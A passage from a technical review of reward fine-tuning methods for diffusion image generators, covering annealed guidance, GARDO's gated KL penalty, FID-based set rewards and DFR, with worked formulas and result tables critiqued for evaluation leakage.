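Halving the adapter therefore corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and reducing it to a quarter to $\alpha = 3$. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning has reached a minimum and that the approximation holds back to the base model. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a generator whose score is still rising. The derivation also doesn't predict how the images change, since a small change in weights can alter some images greatly.

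Scaling shrinks the whole change to the weights, regardless of what each part does. If a generator has learned both to count and to oversaturate colours, scaling by $a = 0.5$ weakens both behaviours. Scaling also applies at every sampling step, although early steps determine an image's overall content and late steps determine its detail.

The same paper therefore proposes Annealed Importance Guidance, which follows the base model in the early sampling steps and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned generator. People in its user study found the results more varied and of higher quality than those of a DRaFT-trained generator. The experiments used PickScore and HPSv2, which largely reward appearance. The method would probably work less well with a counting reward, because the base model would determine the number of objects before the fine-tuned generator took over.

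### How GARDO chooses which images to penalise

GARDO starts from the observation that only images with a falsely high score need restraining. Nobody knows which images those are, so He and colleagues look for disagreement between scorers. For each image $x^i$ in a batch of $B$, they compute

$$U(x^i) = w\big(r(x^i)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat r_n(x^i)\big),$$

where $r$ is the training scorer, $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_K$ are other scorers, and $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats on a given scorer. They used two others, the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward.

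If an image beats 90% of its batch on the training scorer but only 30% and 20% on the other two, then $U = 0.90 - (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.65$, which marks it as suspicious. An image that beats 90% on all three has $U = 0$. Because the formula uses ranks, the scorers can have different scales.

One update goes as follows:

1. Generate 24 images for each prompt, score them, and compute each image's advantage within its group.
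2. Reduce the positive advantages of images that closely resemble another in the group.
3. Compute $U$ and apply the KL penalty only to the images with the highest values, about 10%.
4. Update the generator.
5. If the divergence from the comparison model exceeds 0.0001, or 100 updates have passed since the last reset, replace the comparison model with a copy of the current generator.

The KL penalty measures the generator's distance from the comparison model in step 5, which begins as the base model. He and colleagues reset the comparison model because a generator that has improved a great deal is far from the base model everywhere, so the penalty would outweigh the reward and learning would stall.

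GARDO's penalty limits how fast the generator moves, but resetting the reference model allows unlimited total drift. A run of 2,000 updates includes at least 20 resets. If the generator moves up to the threshold before each of 20 resets, always in the same direction, it ends up 20 times as far from the base model as it was at the first reset. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, a penalty measured from the base model would have reached 400 times the threshold.

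Step 2 is the variety bonus. Each image has a feature vector from DINOv3, a general image-recognition network, and $d_i$ is the cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the group. If the advantage $A_i$ is positive, it is multiplied by $d_i$. For two images with an advantage of 1, one 0.30 from its nearest neighbour and the other 0.05, the new advantages are 0.30 and 0.05. Negative advantages stay the same, so a low-scoring image gets no bonus for being unusual.

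This mostly reduces the reward for similar images, though He et al. describe it as amplifying the reward for varied ones. The reduction occurs because $d_i$ is normally well below 1; the average distance between the base model's images is about 0.22.

The penalised share is also meant to adapt, growing by a tenth when the batch's average $U$ exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds and shrinking by a tenth when the average falls below them all. But when no scores are tied, each scorer's ranks have the same average, so the average $U$ is zero however much the scorers disagree. By the published formula, the share therefore responds only to ties, which are common with text accuracy because many images can have perfect text.

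### What GARDO achieved

The text-rendering experiment used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Variety here is the average DINOv3 distance between images for the same prompt, times 100.

| Version | Updates | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Uniform penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
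| GARDO without variety bonus | 600 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

At 600 updates, GARDO had learned to render text almost as fast as the version without a penalty, and it kept the base model's preference score (HPSv3) and nearly all of its variety. By 1,400 updates, text accuracy had risen further, but HPSv3 and variety had both dropped below the base model's. This slow decline is consistent with the resets letting the generator drift.

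On GenEval, the cost was clearer. All fine-tuned versions in the next table trained for 2,000 updates.

| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Aesthetic (in gate) | ImageReward (in gate) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
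| GARDO without variety bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO recovered most of the quality lost when training without a penalty, but its HPSv3 score of 9.27 is still below the base model's 9.70. The GARDO paper lists all five quality measures in its tests as "unseen", but two of them, the aesthetics predictor and ImageReward, helped to decide which images to penalise, so they are not held-out scorers. Scores on both ended above the base model's, while scores on PickScore and HPSv3, which had no part in training, ended below. The fifth measure, a CLIP score for how well images match the prompt, rose from 28.2 to 29.4.

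The variety score has the same problem, because DINOv3 supplied both the bonus and the measurement. Variety rose to 24.95 with the bonus and fell to 19.98 without it, but the rise may partly reflect training on the measure.

GARDO also differs from the uniform-penalty version in several ways. Its penalty is four times as strong but applies to about a tenth of the images, so it averages 0.004 per image, compared with 0.01 for the uniform version. The model would also have learned faster with a uniform penalty of 0.004. GARDO's pseudocode includes division by the group's standard deviation, which the uniform version omits. No version in the tables separates the gate from the resets or penalises a random 10% of images, so it is unclear how much the choice of images contributes.

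GARDO's main benefit may be speed. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO, which applies a uniform penalty, also reached 0.95 on GenEval with the same generator. Relative to the base model, Flow-GRPO raised PickScore by 0.03 and ImageReward by 0.16, while GARDO lowered PickScore by 0.06 and raised ImageReward by 0.12. But Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 training steps, according to Zheng and colleagues, and GARDO needed 2,000.

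The method did well on the counting test, scoring 0.77 on the training task, 0.38 with ten objects and 0.18 with eleven. It also worked with DiffusionNFT, reaching 0.95 on GenEval after 400 updates, while a uniform penalty reached only 0.72 in the same time. It also raised HPSv3 to 12.17. But variety fell to 14.57, a third below the base model's, despite the bonus.

The gate can't detect a flaw when all three scorers rate the flawed images too highly. The aesthetics predictor offers little protection against distorted bodies, since it scored the flawed image higher more than half the time in Hong and colleagues' test. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* adapts the penalty differently. With DiffusionNFT, this led to fewer blank white backgrounds while scores stayed high.

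### Scoring a whole set of images

GARDO's gate and its training scorer rate each image separately, so neither registers a loss of variety. A score for a whole set can. FID is one example, since it compares both the mean and the spread of the features in two sets of images. For a single feature with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, the distance reduces to

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2.$$

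If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and a collapsed generator has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is $0 + 1.5^2 = 2.25$. The generated set scores badly because its images vary too little, even though each one may look fine.

A set score is awkward as a reward because FID normally needs about 50,000 images and gives them all the same number. Li and colleagues solve this by replacing a few images at a time:

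1. Generate a standing set of 5,000 images, balanced across classes.
2. Pick 50 of them at random and replace them with 50 new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID between the updated set and 5,000 real images. The reward for the 50 new images is this FID with its sign reversed.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, convert the rewards into advantages across the batch, and update the generator on the best quarter.
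5. Regenerate the standing set every ten updates.

If one group lowers the FID to 12.00 and another only to 12.05, training makes the first group's images more probable. All 50 images in a group share the same advantage, so a poor image in a good group also becomes more probable, but this should average out over many groups.

The method was tested on SiT-XL, which generates images of a requested ImageNet class, such as a zebra. After 450 updates, FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. A distance based on DINOv2, a different recognition network from the one behind FID, also fell, from 230.39 to 164.88, so the generator had not merely exploited FID's network. Training on ImageReward instead, until the score levelled off, raised FID to 34.26, and the images lost variety and acquired rainbow patterns.

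Li and colleagues set the KL weight to 0 and used real images to restrain the generator instead. The advantage over a penalty tied to the base model is that the generator can correct the base model's distortions without being penalised for the change. The reward added little computation, with the FID calculation taking 8% of each update's time.

The generator kept most of its variety. Coverage, the share of real images with a generated image close by, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Recall, which measures how much of the real variety the generator reproduces, fell from 0.753 to 0.726. The method is also sensitive to its settings, as a standing set of 7,500 images gave worse results than one of 5,000 or 10,000.

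More seriously, the gains largely disappeared with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. In response, Li and colleagues used the set reward to learn only eight weights, for averaging eight checkpoints from the original training of another generator, EDM2. This works with the deterministic sampler, but the gains were modest, from 3.74 to 3.52 for the smallest EDM2 model and from 2.57 to 2.52 for the next size.

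A reward based on FID against real photographs also does not measure whether images match anything the user asks for beyond the class. To use the method with open-ended prompts, developers would need a representative set of images for each kind of prompt, which Li and colleagues leave to future work.

Passaro and colleagues avoid that requirement by comparing the generator's images with the base model's images for the same prompt. They argue that the usual KL penalty is aimed at the wrong thing. It compares the two generators' sampling paths, and the divergence between paths splits into two parts:

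$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{paths}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\text{finished images}) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{paths to a given image})\big].$$

The last term is never negative, so the penalty can rise even if the finished images stay exactly the same.

Their method, DFR, keeps a penalty of this kind for stability and adds a set-level term to each image's reward. In the version that needs no recognition network, the term is the image's average distance from the others in its group minus its average distance from the base model's images. Suppose a group contains three near-copies 0.1 from each other and a fourth image 0.6 from each of them, and each of the four is on average 0.5 from the base model's images. Each copy gets $0.27 - 0.5 = -0.23$, and the fourth image gets $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. If the fourth were a meaningless pattern 0.9 from the base model's images, it would get $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$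 and rank below the copies.

At equal training scores, DFR's images were up to 29% more varied than those of generators trained with only a KL penalty, and up to 12% closer to the base model's output. In one GenEval comparison, the images were 9% more varied, but training took 7% longer. The base model's images are still the target, so the set term also discourages the generator from moving away from the base model's mistakes.
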